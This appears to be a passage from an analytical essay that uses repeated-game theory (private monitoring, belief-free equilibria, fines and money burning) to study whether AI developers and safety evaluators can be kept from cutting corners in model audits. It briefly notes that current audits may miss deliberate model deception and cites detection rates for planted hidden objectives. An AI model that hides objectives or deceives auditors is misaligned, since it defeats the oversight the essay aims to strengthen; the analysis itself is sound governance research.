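In the first equation, the withdrawn party collects 1.5 and can do so again only if its partner misses the breach, which happens with probability 0.1. The second equation describes the same situation for the honest partner. In the third, both get good results with probability 0.81, and each has a 0.09 probability of being the only one to get a false alarm. The solutions are W ≈ 1.65, S ≈ −0.55 and B ≈ 4.02. Multiplying these totals by 1 − δ, or 0.1, gives averages per round of 0.165, −0.055 and 0.402.

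The plan would be worth only 0.402 per round to each party even if both followed it, because every round has a 19% chance that at least one of two honest parties gets a false alarm and withdraws.

But the parties will not follow the plan. Suppose the developer gets a bad result in the first round. Under the plan, the evaluator was certainly honest in that round, so the developer knows the result is a false alarm. It also knows that the evaluator got a good result with probability 0.9, in which case the evaluator will stay honest. The developer can ignore its bad result and otherwise keep to the plan, or it can withdraw.

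| Developer's response | Evaluator still honest (90%) | Evaluator withdrawn (10%) | Expected value per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ignore the bad result** | 0.402 | −0.055 | 0.356 |
| **Withdraw** | 0.165 | 0 | 0.148 |

Ignoring the result is worth more than twice as much to the developer as acting on it, so the developer carries on as before. The evaluator would do the same. But if each party expects the other to ignore a bad result from the first round, each can cut corners in that round and collect 1.5 without punishment, so the plan fails at its first step.

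The plan still fails if parties wait for stronger evidence. A party does better by withdrawing only if it believes the chance that its partner is still honest is below about 19%. After a long run of good results, its estimate is about 89%, and one bad result lowers that only to 42%. A party that gets only bad results from the start puts the chance at 90% after the first, 45% after the second and 7.5% after the third. It would therefore want to withdraw only after three bad results in a row, even though each result is right 90% of the time.

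### Independent and correlated errors

A good result in the first round also leaves the developer 90% sure that the evaluator is still honest and unalarmed. False alarms are independent, so a party that gets one learns nothing about what the other party saw. The developer therefore has the same belief about the evaluator after either result, and no reason to react differently to the two.

Hitoshi Matsushima showed in 1991 that the problem is general. According to Sekiguchi (2000), in *On the Role of Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, he proved that if private results are independent and nobody randomises, then in general the parties play an equilibrium of the one-round game in every round. In the running example, both always cut corners. The proof assumes that a party ignores information that has no bearing on its choice. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction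 to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, traces the difficulty of such games to the lack of common information. The parties could create some by disclosing their results to each other later.

Correlated errors make the threat of punishment more believable. In the correlated case described earlier, a developer that gets a bad result in the first round believes there is only a 50% chance that the evaluator is still unalarmed, down from 90%. But at δ = 0.9, the developer still does better by ignoring the result, which is worth 0.196 per round, than by withdrawing, which is worth 0.082.

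Patience is a disadvantage here because a patient party values a continuing relationship too much to give it up at even odds. Bhaskar and Obara (2000) give the exact condition under which permanent withdrawal works without randomisation in *Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Private Monitoring*. In the correlated example, it works if δ is between about 0.43 and 0.61, but it does not work at any δ if results are independent.

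Patient parties can get into this range by holding a public lottery after each round that, with a certain probability, requires both to disregard all past results and start again. The lottery can be anything that both can see and neither controls. Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi (2004), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Observation Costs*, suggest the last digits of the Dow Jones index. A one-in-three chance of a fresh start makes parties with δ = 0.9 treat each punishment as if δ were 0.6. Withdrawing after a bad first-round result is then slightly better than ignoring it, and honest testing is worth about 0.84 per round.

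Correlation between the errors the two parties make when both are honest strengthens this threat. Giving them separate tools would make their results more independent, which might improve the evidence about the model but would weaken the threat.

### Almost-shared results

Even if correlation helps, private results that nearly always agree often work less well than shared ones, as George Mailath and Stephen Morris showed in *Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring* (2002). Permanent withdrawal can be an equilibrium when the parties share results but fail to be one when their results differ, however rarely.

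Mailath and Morris (2005), in *Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring*, explain how private results can undo the threat of punishment. In their example, the parties receive nearly identical copies of a single good-or-bad verdict. Suppose that a good verdict is less likely when both cut corners than when only one does, as seems natural for an audit. The developer gets a bad verdict, withdraws and starts cutting corners, but then sees a long run of good verdicts. These are more likely if the evaluator is still honest, so the developer gradually becomes convinced that the evaluator never saw the bad verdict. Eventually the developer would rather return to honesty than keep punishing, so permanent withdrawal is no longer an equilibrium. If good verdicts were more likely when both cut corners than when only one did, the same run would strengthen the developer's belief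 that the evaluator had also withdrawn, and permanent withdrawal would remain an equilibrium.

Forgiveness can make matters worse. Suppose that each party withdraws only after seeing a second bad verdict, however long after the first. After years of good verdicts, the developer sees its first bad one. Under the plan, it should stay honest. But over so many rounds, the evaluator has probably already seen a bad verdict that the developer did not. The evaluator almost certainly saw the latest one too, which would be its second, so the developer should expect the evaluator to withdraw. Mailath and Morris find that this plan always fails when there are even small differences between what the parties privately see.

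The remedy is to have each party act only on the last few results, so that an old disagreement stops mattering once those results are out of date. The two readers of transcripts in the earlier example agree about 98% of the time, so the chance that they agreed in each of the last three rounds is about 94%, but over fifty rounds it is only 37%. A plan designed for shared results still works when results are close enough to shared, provided that it depends only on a limited number of recent results and leaves each party strictly better off following it. Mailath and Morris (2005) also show that when private signals are rich enough, plans with limited memory are essentially the only ones that can coordinate the parties.

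How much a short memory reduces what parties can achieve is unknown in general. Mailath and Morris cite work by Cole and Kocherlakota showing that the reduction is large in some versions of the prisoner's dilemma if both parties must always respond in the same way. A short memory also fits auditing practice poorly, since an evaluator that caught a developer doctoring a model would be very unlikely to ignore it three rounds later.

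### Starting with some doubt

Permanent withdrawal fails because each party begins certain that the other is honest. Sekiguchi (1997), in *Efficiency in repeated prisoner's dilemma with private monitoring*, made it work by removing that certainty. Before the first round, each party secretly chooses at random whether to be honest until it gets a bad result or to cut corners from the start. A bad result in the first round might then mean that the partner chose to cut corners, so the party that gets it has reason to withdraw.

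The probabilities must leave each party indifferent between the two plans, or it would not randomise. Bhaskar and Obara extended the idea to every prisoner's dilemma, removing a restriction on payoffs in Sekiguchi's first version. Their equilibrium also specifies what a party should do after it departs from the plan.

The running example satisfies their conditions if δ is between about 0.45 and 0.62. Parties with a δ of 0.9 can reach this range by using the same kind of lottery as before, but with a 50% chance of a fresh start after each round, which lowers the effective δ to 0.45. Each party then chooses the honest plan with probability 88% and otherwise starts by cutting corners. Withdrawing is better for a party if the chance that its partner is still honest is below 88.3%. That chance is 88.7% after a good result in the first round, so the party stays honest, and 41% after a bad result,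 so it withdraws.

This restores much, but not all, of the relationship's value. Each party gets about 0.76 per round. With shared results, each gets 0.94 when only one party is policed and about 0.87 when both are policed separately. The shortfall depends heavily on the error rate, and the same method could deliver about 0.98 if results were wrong only 1% of the time. The theorems of Sekiguchi and of Bhaskar and Obara guarantee nearly full value only as errors become very rare. Brundage and colleagues judge that no current audit can rule out significant deception, which suggests that AI auditing is far from that level of accuracy.

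If the parties have no lottery, they can treat their relationship as several separate games. With seven games, the first takes rounds 1, 8, 15 and so on, the second takes rounds 2, 9, 16 and so on, and a bad result in one game has no effect on the others. Each game's next round is seven rounds away, so the effective δ is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. The payoff falls to about 0.66 because the parties can only choose a whole number of games, so they cannot set the effective δ exactly. The evaluator would also have to trust a developer in one round after suspecting it of fraud in the round before.

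Starting in bad faith is a serious drawback in itself. With an even chance of a fresh start after every round, each party makes a new choice every second round on average, and 12% of those choices are to cheat. Both parties might accept this to sustain an equilibrium, but users of a model that passed a doctored test have no say in it. Belief-free equilibria, a different family of strategies, avoid the delicate updating of beliefs by keeping each party indifferent in almost every round, so its beliefs about what the other has seen do not matter.

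Miyagawa and colleagues use randomisation for another purpose, to give each party a reason to check on the other. In their model, each party gets a noisy private result for free and can also pay to see exactly what its partner did. Nobody would pay to check a partner known to be honest, so each party must sometimes act unpredictably. Miyagawa and colleagues prove that the folk theorem then holds. The check can be arbitrarily expensive because patient parties need it only occasionally. But it must be exact, and an evaluator cannot buy an exact check of an AI developer if even the best available audit can miss deliberate deception.

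### One plan for every level of patience

Sekiguchi's repair also requires the parties to know the discount factor precisely. The 88% in the example is correct for an effective δ of 0.45. If the effective δ were 0.5, a party would prefer the honest plan whenever it saw more than a 74% chance that its partner was honest, so at 88% it would never start by cheating. Its partner would know this and would no longer have the doubt that made a bad result worth acting on.

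Cavounidis and colleagues formalized this weakness in a theorem. They define a Blackwell equilibrium as strategies that remain an equilibrium at every discount factor above some threshold. In a prisoner's dilemma where results are private and independent, and every result is always possible, the only Blackwell outcome is the one-round equilibrium in every round, so in the running example both parties always cut corners.

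The proof is short. Matsushima's argument already rules out equilibria without indifference, so consider the first round in which a party is indifferent between honesty and cutting corners. Being honest in that round costs 0.5 immediately, whatever the partner does. Let x₁ be the difference that honesty makes to the party's expected payoff one round later, x₂ the difference two rounds later, and so on. Indifference requires

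−0.5 + δx₁ + δ²x₂ + … = 0.

The strategies are fixed, so none of the x's depends on δ. For the party to remain indifferent over a range of discount factors, the sum must be zero throughout that range. A power series is zero throughout a range only if all its terms are zero. But the first term is −0.5, so the party cannot be indifferent over any range of discount factors, however narrow.

The requirement is reasonable for safety testing. Cavounidis and colleagues point out that parties often do not know how long a relationship will last, and that a "player" may be a group of people with different levels of patience. Neither OpenAI nor Transluce can say exactly how likely their planned second assessment is. A developer's safety and product teams probably give different weight to next year's relationship with an evaluator.

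The theorem applies only to exactly optimal strategies, so it does not rule out parties that follow a plan even though they could gain slightly by abandoning it. It also depends on the payoffs. In a hawk–dove game, yielding to an aggressive partner is better than fighting, and Cavounidis and colleagues give an example of such a game in which patient players do respond to independent private results that are right 90% of the time. The safety-testing payoffs would form a game of this type if being honest with a cheating partner were worth +0.3 to each party instead of −0.5.

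The most important assumption is independence, which Cavounidis and colleagues describe as a special case. The role of randomisation under private results in general remains an open question. In the correlated example, permanent withdrawal doesn't require either party to randomise, so neither has to be exactly indifferent. If a public lottery gives the parties a 40% chance of a fresh start after each round, the same plan works for every δ above about 0.71, and at δ = 0.9 it is worth about 0.87 per round. Real engagements are probably closer to this correlated example than to the independent case in the theorem.

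## Strategies that keep testing honest without payments or reports

With private results, permanent withdrawal fails because a party that gets a bad result has to guess whether its partner is still honest. Compte (2002), in *On failing to cooperate when monitoring is private*, proved that even in equilibrium, if nobody returns to honesty after starting to cut corners, very patient parties each get almost nothing more than they would if both always cut corners. Better strategies let parties return to honesty, and the best-known ones also remove the need to guess.

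In a belief-free equilibrium, each party's strategy is optimal whatever it believes the other has seen, so a party would keep to its plan even if it learned its partner's entire record of results. *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2004) generalized the idea. The first examples, both for the prisoner's dilemma, came from *The repeated prisoner's dilemma with imperfect private monitoring* (Piccione, 2002) and *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Ely and Välimäki, 1999; journal version 2002). Ely and Välimäki's strategy can be worked out by hand because it has only two states, whereas Piccione's has infinitely many.

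### The two-state scheme

Each party is in either a rewarding state, in which it is honest, or a punishing state, in which it cuts corners. A party in the rewarding state that gets a bad result switches to the punishing state with probability β. A party in the punishing state that gets a good result switches back with probability γ. Otherwise, it stays in its current state. Each party makes these random draws privately.

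Take the developer's point of view. Let R be its average payoff per round, with future rounds discounted, when the evaluator is in the rewarding state, and P the same when the evaluator is in the punishing state. If the evaluator is rewarding, the developer's two options are worth

honest: (1 − δ) + δ[R − εβ(R − P)]

cutting corners: (1 − δ)(1 + g) + δ[R − (1 − ε)β(R − P)].

Cutting corners brings g more now and raises the chance that the evaluator switches from εβ to (1 − ε)β. The scheme sets β so that the two options are worth the same:

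(1 − δ)g = δβ(1 − 2ε)(R − P).

Both options are then worth R. Putting this into the first line gives

R = 1 − gε/(1 − 2ε).

If the evaluator is punishing, honesty costs the developer l now but makes a good result, and so a return to the rewarding state, more likely. Setting γ so that the developer is again indifferent gives

P = lε/(1 − 2ε).

In the running example, R is 0.9375 and P is 0.0625. The developer's payoff depends only on the evaluator's state, and nothing the developer does can improve it, so the developer gains nothing by guessing what the evaluator has seen. The same is true of the evaluator, whose payoff depends only on the developer's state.

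If both parties start in the rewarding state, each can expect a payoff of 0.9375 per round. This is higher than the 0.76 from the equilibrium in which the parties start with some doubt about each other. It is also higher than the 0.87 from shared results when both parties are policed separately, because under these strategies a false alarm about the developer lowers only the developer's payoff.

The calculation never uses the developer's own results about the evaluator, so it doesn't matter whether the two parties' errors are correlated. A developer and an evaluator sharing a faulty test environment could use the same β and γ as a pair with separate tools, as long as each result is wrong equally often.

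### What an evaluator would do after a bad result

At δ = 0.9, β and γ are both about 7.9%. After a bad result, an honest evaluator would stay honest 92% of the time and otherwise start searching shallowly. It would then have a 7.9% chance of returning to honest testing each time it got a good result.

The evaluator first starts punishing an honest developer after about 126 rounds on average, and the punishment lasts about 14 rounds. With a developer that always cuts corners, punishment starts after about 14 rounds and lasts about 126. Although the evaluator forgives nearly every individual result, the scheme distinguishes well between an honest developer and a persistent cheat.

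Less patient parties need to react more strongly. At δ of about 0.42, both probabilities reach 100%, so each party is honest after a good result and cuts corners after a bad one, which is a version of tit for tat. Below that value, even certain punishment comes too late to offset the temptation to cut corners.

Honesty declines gradually, which the average of 0.9375 does not show. Because the example has g = l, each party in effect copies its latest result with probability 7.9% and otherwise repeats what it did before. Mistakes accumulate, and one party's switch tends to cause the other's. If both start honest, the chance that a given party is still honest falls to about 93% after ten rounds and 75% after 44, and eventually settles at 50%. The parties give most of this decline little weight because it comes late and they discount the future, but it would fully affect users of the models that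 the evaluator tests in year twenty.

A public lottery largely removes this problem by sometimes sending both parties back to the rewarding state, like the fresh starts described earlier. With a 50% chance of a fresh start after each round, β and γ must rise to about 87%, because a punishment has less time to take effect. Each party's expected payoff stays at 0.9375, and each is honest in about 93% of rounds however long the relationship lasts.

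An evaluator seems unlikely to adopt the scheme as it stands, because it would usually have to ignore strong evidence that a developer had doctored a model. When it did respond, it would have to do poor work in secret and publish a report it knew to be shallow. Openly refusing to continue would be more honest, but the developer would see the refusal, which would give both parties a shared result and change the game. The scheme is useful mainly as a proof that private results do not by themselves rule out honest testing.

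### How much error the scheme can bear

More error lowers the reward and weakens the punishment. The table shows this effect in the running example and gives the switching probability for δ = 0.9.

| Error rate ε | Payoff when partner rewards | Payoff when partner punishes | Lowest workable δ | Switching probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.34 | 5.7% |
| **10%** | 0.938 | 0.063 | 0.42 | 7.9% |
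| **20%** | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0.56 | 13.9% |
| **30%** | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.83 | 55.6% |

At ε = 1/3, both payoffs equal 0.5, so being punished is no worse than being rewarded and the scheme has nothing left to threaten with. In general, R exceeds P only if

ε < 1/(2 + g + l).

Neither β nor γ can exceed 1, which gives the condition on patience:

δ/(1 − δ) ≥ max(g, l)/(1 − (2 + g + l)ε).

In the running example, the right-hand side is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, which gives the 0.42 in the table. Iwasaki, Sekiguchi and colleagues (2016) state the same condition in a different form in *Repeated multimarket contact with observation errors*, and note that the scheme yields the highest average payoff of any belief-free equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma.

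Exposure affects the threshold here, although it had no effect when each party saw every breach. For the pair to recover, a party must be willing to be honest while its partner is punishing it. The more it loses by doing so, the more its partner must offer in return, and the milder the punishment becomes overall.

If false alarms and missed breaches are not equally likely, they do different damage. With a false-alarm rate α and a detection rate d, the payoffs become

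R = 1 − gα/(d − α) and P = l(1 − d)/(d − α).

False alarms directly reduce the reward. Missed breaches weaken the punishment, because a party that cuts corners while being punished may still get a good result and be let off. Even with no false alarms, the scheme works in the running example only if the detection rate is above one third.

Measured detection rates are not comfortably above that level. The AI agent's 13% success rate at finding a planted objective would be too low even if it never raised a false alarm. Its pooled rate of 42% would be enough if it wrongly flagged fewer than about 9% of clean models, but nobody measured its false alarm rate.

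Iwasaki and colleagues also consider parties that play several games at once, as a developer and an evaluator with several assignments running do. They model firms that compete in several markets, with errors that are independent across markets. Under their strategy, the chance of switching depends on the pattern of bad results across all the games, and a punishing party cuts corners in only some games. With enough games, the payoff per game exceeds what the two-state scheme achieves in each game separately. Two games are not enough in the running example, where their formula gives about 0.91 per game at δ = 0.9, slightly less than the two-state scheme's 0.9375.

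### What stronger theorems add

The limit of one third applies only to the two-state scheme, not to the game itself. The scheme fails if each check is wrong 40% of the time. But if the evaluator runs five independent checks in each round and goes by the majority, its error rate falls to about 32%. The scheme then works again for very patient parties, provided the errors are random.

Matsushima (2004), in *Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, proved the folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma without any condition on accuracy. The results can be wrong 49% of the time if they are independent and the parties are patient enough. The method combines the two-state idea with review blocks, periods at the end of which a party judges all the results together. Over 1,000 rounds with a 40% error rate, an honest partner produces about 400 bad results and a constant cheat about 600. Chance typically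 shifts either count by only about 15, so the two are easy to tell apart.

Independent errors keep a party from giving up on honesty partway through a block. If errors were correlated, a developer that got many bad results about the evaluator might infer that the evaluator had also got many about it, conclude that it had already failed the review, and stop being honest. When errors are independent, the developer can't infer from its own results how its review is going.

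Matsushima's theorem best fits the running example. It implies that sufficiently patient parties can get as close as they like to the full payoff of 1, so even the loss of 0.0625 comes from the simple scheme rather than from the results being private. The theorem would not apply exactly when both parties depend on the same test environment. *Efficiency in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Imperfect Private Monitoring* covers part of that gap by obtaining nearly full cooperation with correlated and inaccurate results, as long as a party learns more about its partner's result from its own conduct than from its own result. *Characterizing Belief-Free Review-Strategy Equilibrium Payoffs under Conditional Independence* extends the method to larger groups and finds that it tolerates a slight departure from independence.

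Ely and colleagues found that belief-free equilibria can sustain many outcomes but generally fall short of a folk theorem outside the prisoner's dilemma, even as errors vanish. This limitation matters for safety testing because each party has more than two options. A developer can withhold logs, train to the test or switch models, and these may call for different responses.

*The Folk Theorem for Games with Private Almost-Perfect Monitoring* (Hörner and Olszewski, 2006) proves the folk theorem for nearly all finite games, with any number of parties. Its strategies are required to be belief-free only at the start of each block of rounds, so within a block a party may have to reason about what the others have seen. This works because almost perfect results leave each party nearly certain of what happened. The theorem guarantees that each of these games can tolerate some small error rate, but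 present AI audits are unlikely to be accurate enough for it to apply.

For years, it was a well-known open question whether the folk theorem holds in general when results are private. Sugaya (2011) showed in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* that it does, apart from exceptional cases, if each party's results can take enough different values. The 2022 journal version covers two parties and needs neither messages nor a public lottery.

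Sugaya's 2011 proof requires at least six possible audit results when there are two parties with two actions each. An audit that can only return "good" or "bad" does not qualify, but one with six grades could. The extra grades must carry information about conduct, so splitting "bad" into five labels at random would not help.

Sugaya's strategies also divide the game into long blocks. At the start of each block, each party chooses either a generous or a harsh plan towards its partner, and both plans are optimal for it whatever has happened before. The parties tell each other which plan they have chosen at the start of the block and report what they saw at the end. They have no other channel, so they send these messages through their actions, and the partner has to infer them from noisy results. In safety testing, an evaluator would convey its suspicions through a prearranged pattern of thorough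 and shallow tests.

Iwasaki and colleagues object that the strategies behind the general folk theorem are excessively complicated and require almost complete patience. The objection seems right for any practical use. These theorems establish what very patient parties could achieve in principle. The limits on every strategy at a given level of patience depend on both patience and monitoring accuracy, as does the one in Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*.

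### Why an indifferent party would punish

In the two-state scheme, a party gains nothing by following the plan. If the evaluator follows it, a developer gets 0.9375 whether it follows the plan, cuts corners in every round, is honest in every round, or decides by tossing a coin. Ely and colleagues prove more generally that any strategy that uses only the actions that are optimal in each round is a best reply to the other party's plan.

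Punishing at least leaves the evaluator no worse off. It gains 0.5 immediately when it starts searching shallowly, then loses exactly as much later through the developer's likely reaction. A weak habit or an internal rule could therefore be enough to keep a party to the plan.

But an equally weak motive could have the opposite effect. The scheme's only punishment is for the evaluator to do its own job badly. If the evaluator's staff take pride in thorough work and value it even slightly more than the model assumes, they will always prefer to be honest and will never punish. A developer that knows this can cut corners in every round and collect 1.5 each time.

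A mistake about patience has the same effect. Cavounidis and colleagues proved that no such indifference can hold over a range of discount factors. For example, suppose the parties set their switching probabilities for δ = 0.9. A developer whose true δ is 0.95 strictly prefers to be honest in every round, so it never punishes the evaluator. One whose δ is 0.85 strictly prefers to cut corners in every round. But at a true δ of 0.91, the developer gives up only about 0.03 in total each time it cuts corners because the plan requires it, so parties that do not pursue every small gain might keep to the plan.

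Economists often defend randomisation with an argument from John Harsanyi. He argued that each party's costs fluctuate slightly from day to day in ways that only it observes. Each party therefore strictly prefers the action it takes, without deliberately randomising, but its choice looks random to its partner. For example, an evaluator might punish in weeks when its staff are busy and carry on in weeks when they are not.

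It is doubtful that the defence works here. In *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, Heller (2017) cites a result by Marcin Pęski for games with such fluctuations. If strategies depend only on a limited number of past rounds and private results are rich enough, the parties play a one-round equilibrium in every round, so here both always cut corners. The theorem assumes infinitely many possible results, so it does not cover an audit that returns only good or bad. Cavounidis and colleagues leave open which equilibria survive if payoffs fluctuate and the plan must also work for all sufficiently patient parties.

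### Whether the equilibrium is stable

Heller's own objection starts from a large population whose members meet in pairs for long relationships, and in which more successful strategies spread. Everyone initially uses a belief-free strategy, then a few members try something else. If those few do better than the rest, the population moves away from the original equilibrium. This objection does not depend on fluctuating costs or on mistakes about patience.

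In the running example at δ = 0.9, a few members who always cut corners are enough. The table gives a member's average payoff per round.

| Strategy | Partner uses the two-state scheme | Partner always cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Two-state scheme** | 0.9375 | −0.3125 |
| **Always cut corners** | 0.9375 | 0 |

Newcomers do exactly as well as everyone else against partners that use the scheme, because the scheme makes its users' partners indifferent. Against other newcomers, they do better than scheme users do, because a scheme user loses 0.5 in each round in which it is honest with a cheat, and it takes a while to switch. Newcomers are therefore ahead on average, whatever their number. Once they have taken over, a few members who return to the scheme cannot spread it again.

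Heller shows that this weakness is general. In a belief-free equilibrium, the set of optimal actions in any round does not depend on what the parties have seen. Newcomers can ignore their results and always choose the actions from this set that do best against other newcomers. They then do as well against the original population as its own members do, and at least as well against other newcomers as those members do.

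Heller proves that, in the prisoner's dilemma, a belief-free equilibrium can pass a mild test of stability only if both parties always cut corners. An equilibrium fails this test if a series of successful invasions can lead from it to a strategy that resists all further invasion. Many common criteria are stricter. Heller also sketches how to extend this result to belief-free equilibria with review blocks, including Matsushima's. The particular equilibria of Bhaskar and Obara, which rely on initial doubt rather than indifference in almost every round, also fail the test.

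Heller extends his analysis to games with different roles, but developers and evaluators still do not form a large population matched at random. There are few leading developers, and they know who their evaluators are. Something like the first step of the invasion could still happen within a single relationship. A developer whose standards slip under the two-state scheme loses nothing on average, so it has no incentive to correct the drift. Once the evaluator expects the developer to cut corners, the evaluator does better by cutting corners too.

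Heller acknowledges that cooperation can survive invasion when private results are correlated closely enough to be almost shared. Parties can then have strict incentives to respond to recent results and do not need to be indifferent. He also points to Michihiro Kandori's weakly belief-free equilibria, in which a party must form a belief about its partner's latest result but can ignore everything earlier. If results are sufficiently correlated, some of these equilibria give strict reasons to cooperate and are stable. This reply may be the most relevant to safety testing because real audits probably have correlated errors, though they may not be correlated enough.

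Another option is for the parties to tell each other their results. Equilibria of this kind can give strict incentives for conduct, leaving a party indifferent only about whether it reports truthfully. Heller argues that such equilibria pass his test.

Heller reports that Takuo Sugaya and Satoru Takahashi found that, in general, only belief-free equilibria are robust to small changes in how the parties' results arise. In the two-state scheme, for example, the parties need to know how often results are wrong but not how the errors are correlated, which is hard to measure. Heller combines the two findings and concludes that, in the prisoner's dilemma, only constant corner-cutting is robust both to small changes in how results arise and to small changes in partners' behaviour.

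In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015) had laboratory subjects play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with exact observation, with noisy shared results and with noisy private ones. The subjects sustained cooperation in all three settings, though their strategies differed substantially. Cooperation with private results is therefore possible in the laboratory as well as in theory, but the subjects' cooperation does not show that they used belief-free strategies.

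Another experiment, by Matsushima, Tanaka and Toyama and cited by Heller, suggests that people do not behave as the two-state scheme requires. Subjects retaliated more severely when their results were more accurate, whereas the scheme calls for a milder response. In the running example, a party should respond to a bad result with a probability of 13.9% if results are wrong 20% of the time, but only 5.7% if they are wrong 1% of the time. In equilibrium, punishment only has to keep the partner indifferent between testing honestly and cheating, and more accurate results let a milder response do this. The subjects' reaction is still understandable, since an accurate bad result is better evidence of cheating.

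Heller leaves open whether any strategy can sustain stable cooperation when results are private and independent and the parties cannot communicate. He notes that if none can, firms with nearly independent results would have to talk to each other to collude, which would give antitrust authorities a reason to focus on their communications.

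## Payments between the developer and the evaluator

So far the developer and the evaluator have rewarded and punished each other only by testing honestly, cutting corners or leaving. They could instead use payments. A payment only moves money from one party to the other, so it seems less wasteful as a punishment than a bad test or a lost partner.

### Fines for results that both parties see

Suppose that both parties see the result about the developer, and that a court will enforce a contract based on it. After a bad result, the developer must pay the evaluator a fine F. Cutting corners gains the developer g but raises the chance of a fine from α to d, so it does not pay if

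(d − α)F ≥ g, that is, if F ≥ g/(d − α).

In the running example, the fine is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Because of false alarms, an honest developer still pays the evaluator this fine in one round out of ten, an average of 0.0625 per round. If the evaluator owes the developer the same fine after a bad result about itself, the payments cancel out on average and each party earns the full 1 per round.

The fine works even if the parties interact only once, so it does not require them to be patient. Because g and l are equal here, a fine slightly above 0.625 makes honesty the better choice for each party, whatever the other does.

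A higher error rate makes the fine larger but does not waste anything. The fine is 1.25 at an error rate of 30% and 5 at 45%, where it equals the cost of five rounds of honest testing. A small nonprofit might be unable to pay that much, in which case the fine would not deter it.

Side payments can also make it worthwhile for both parties to cut corners. In the running example, the developer gains 0.5 from cutting corners and an honest evaluator loses 1.5, so the developer's gain is too small to compensate the evaluator. But if the developer stood to gain 4 before a big launch, any side payment between 1.5 and 4 would leave both parties better off than honest testing would, at the public's risk. A fine in their own contract does not prevent this, because the two can agree to waive it.

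### The same fine when only one party sees the result

Suppose that only the evaluator sees the developer's audit result. If the evaluator receives the fine, it will report a bad result every time. The developer then loses 0.625 per round however it behaves, so it has no reason to avoid cutting corners. Paying for good results instead does not help. If the evaluator owes the developer a bonus for a good result, it will never report one. If the developer pays the evaluator extra for good reports, the evaluator will always report a good result.

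The general argument has five steps:

1. Nobody but the evaluator sees the result, so payments can depend only on what it reports.
2. The evaluator reports truthfully only if both reports pay it the same. If a bad report paid more, it would report bad after a good result, and the reverse if a good report paid more.
3. Whatever one party pays, the other receives.
4. The developer's income must therefore also be the same after either report.
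5. The developer then gains 0.5 by cutting corners and loses nothing.

Making the evaluator pay the developer a penalty whenever the developer disputes an unfavorable report would not fix this problem. The developer would dispute every unfavorable report, including the accurate ones, to collect the penalty.

*Stochastic contracts and subjective evaluations* (Lang, 2023) explains why dividing a fixed sum between the developer and the evaluator does not reward honest testing. Once the testing is over, the parties divide the sum by sending messages, which is a constant-sum game. Each party can guarantee itself the same expected amount whatever it has seen or done, so a developer that cut corners can secure as much money as an honest one. According to Lang, economists noticed the problem in the 1980s, and several have since proved it formally.

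A flat fee meets the requirement for truthful reporting, and so does METR's policy of taking no payment for its evaluations. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, so even a flat fee may in effect reward good reports by making renewal more likely. In the running example at δ = 0.9, future rounds of honest testing are worth 9 to the evaluator. If a harsh report lowers the chance of renewal by five percentage points, the evaluator loses 0.45 in expectation, almost as much as the 0.5 it could gain by searching shallowly.

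### Assumptions that can be dropped

The argument is valid, so a scheme based on private results can work only if one of the argument's assumptions is false. Some of these assumptions are easy to miss because the five steps do not state them.

| Assumption | What becomes possible without it |
|---|---|
| **Only the evaluator sees the result** | A fine can depend on the result itself |
| **Whatever one party pays, the other receives** | A payment to an outsider can punish the developer without rewarding the evaluator |
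| **A report affects the evaluator only through money** | The loss of a good partner can discourage a false accusation |
| **Both parties feel the same about risk** | A gamble can hurt one party without enriching the other |
| **The evaluator will lie for any gain, however small** | Small fines can work |

Part of the evidence can sometimes be shared. For example, a contract could attach a fine to a refused request for training logs.

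An evaluator's dislike of lying also helps, but only in proportion to its strength. If the evaluator dislikes lying as much as losing 0.1, the developer can pay it a fine of up to 0.1 and it will still report truthfully. A fine of 0.1 deters the developer from cutting corners only when the temptation to do so is below 0.08, but in the running example the temptation is 0.5.

### Burning money

The classic solution is money burning, in which one party loses something that the other does not gain. *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation* (Macleod, 2003) brought it into the standard theory of employment contracts. The employer commits to pay out the same total whatever it reports about the worker. The worker gets all of it after a good evaluation but only part after a bad one, with the rest going to an outsider. The employer saves nothing by giving a bad evaluation, so it has no reason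 to lie, and the worker still has a reason to work.

In safety testing, the developer would pay 0.625 to an outsider whenever the evaluator reported a bad result. The evaluator would earn the same whatever it reported, so it could report truthfully. An honest developer would lose 0.0625 per round to false alarms, and this time neither party would receive the money. If the evaluator faced the same penalty, each party would earn 0.9375 per round.

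Each party also gets 0.9375 under the two-state scheme, in which a party punishes its partner by secretly cutting corners. The figures match because in both cases the punishment has to lower a party's payoff by 0.625 and a false alarm triggers it one time in ten. But with money burning, both parties are honest in every round, however long they work together. Money burning works at any discount factor, even if the parties' errors are correlated. The court enforcing it only needs to know what the evaluator reported, not whether the report was right.

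Grading results more finely can make the loss much smaller. Suppose an honest developer gets a mildly bad result 9% of the time and a severely bad one 1% of the time, while a developer that cuts corners gets them 40% and 50% of the time. If the developer pays only after severe results, the penalty has to rise to about 1.02, but the expected loss falls from 0.0625 to about 0.01 per round. A severe result is fifty times as likely after corner-cutting as after honesty, so an honest developer rarely pays the penalty. Macleod likewise finds that pay varies less than it would if outsiders could verify performance. *On The (Relative) Merits of Money Burning For Optimal Contracting* (Gonzalez-Morin and Martimort, 2026) explains that the parties in Macleod's model burn money only after the worst performance.

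In *Subjective Evaluation versus Public Information*, Bester and Münster (2013) found few actual cases of burned money, though they mention baseball teams that fine their players and give the money to charity. Economists often treat burned money as a metaphor for the losses from conflict, such as a long quarrel or the break-up of a useful partnership. That reading makes the theory easier to apply to audits, where lawyers can argue for weeks over a report's wording. But a quarrel usually harms both sides, and nobody can set the loss at exactly 0.625.

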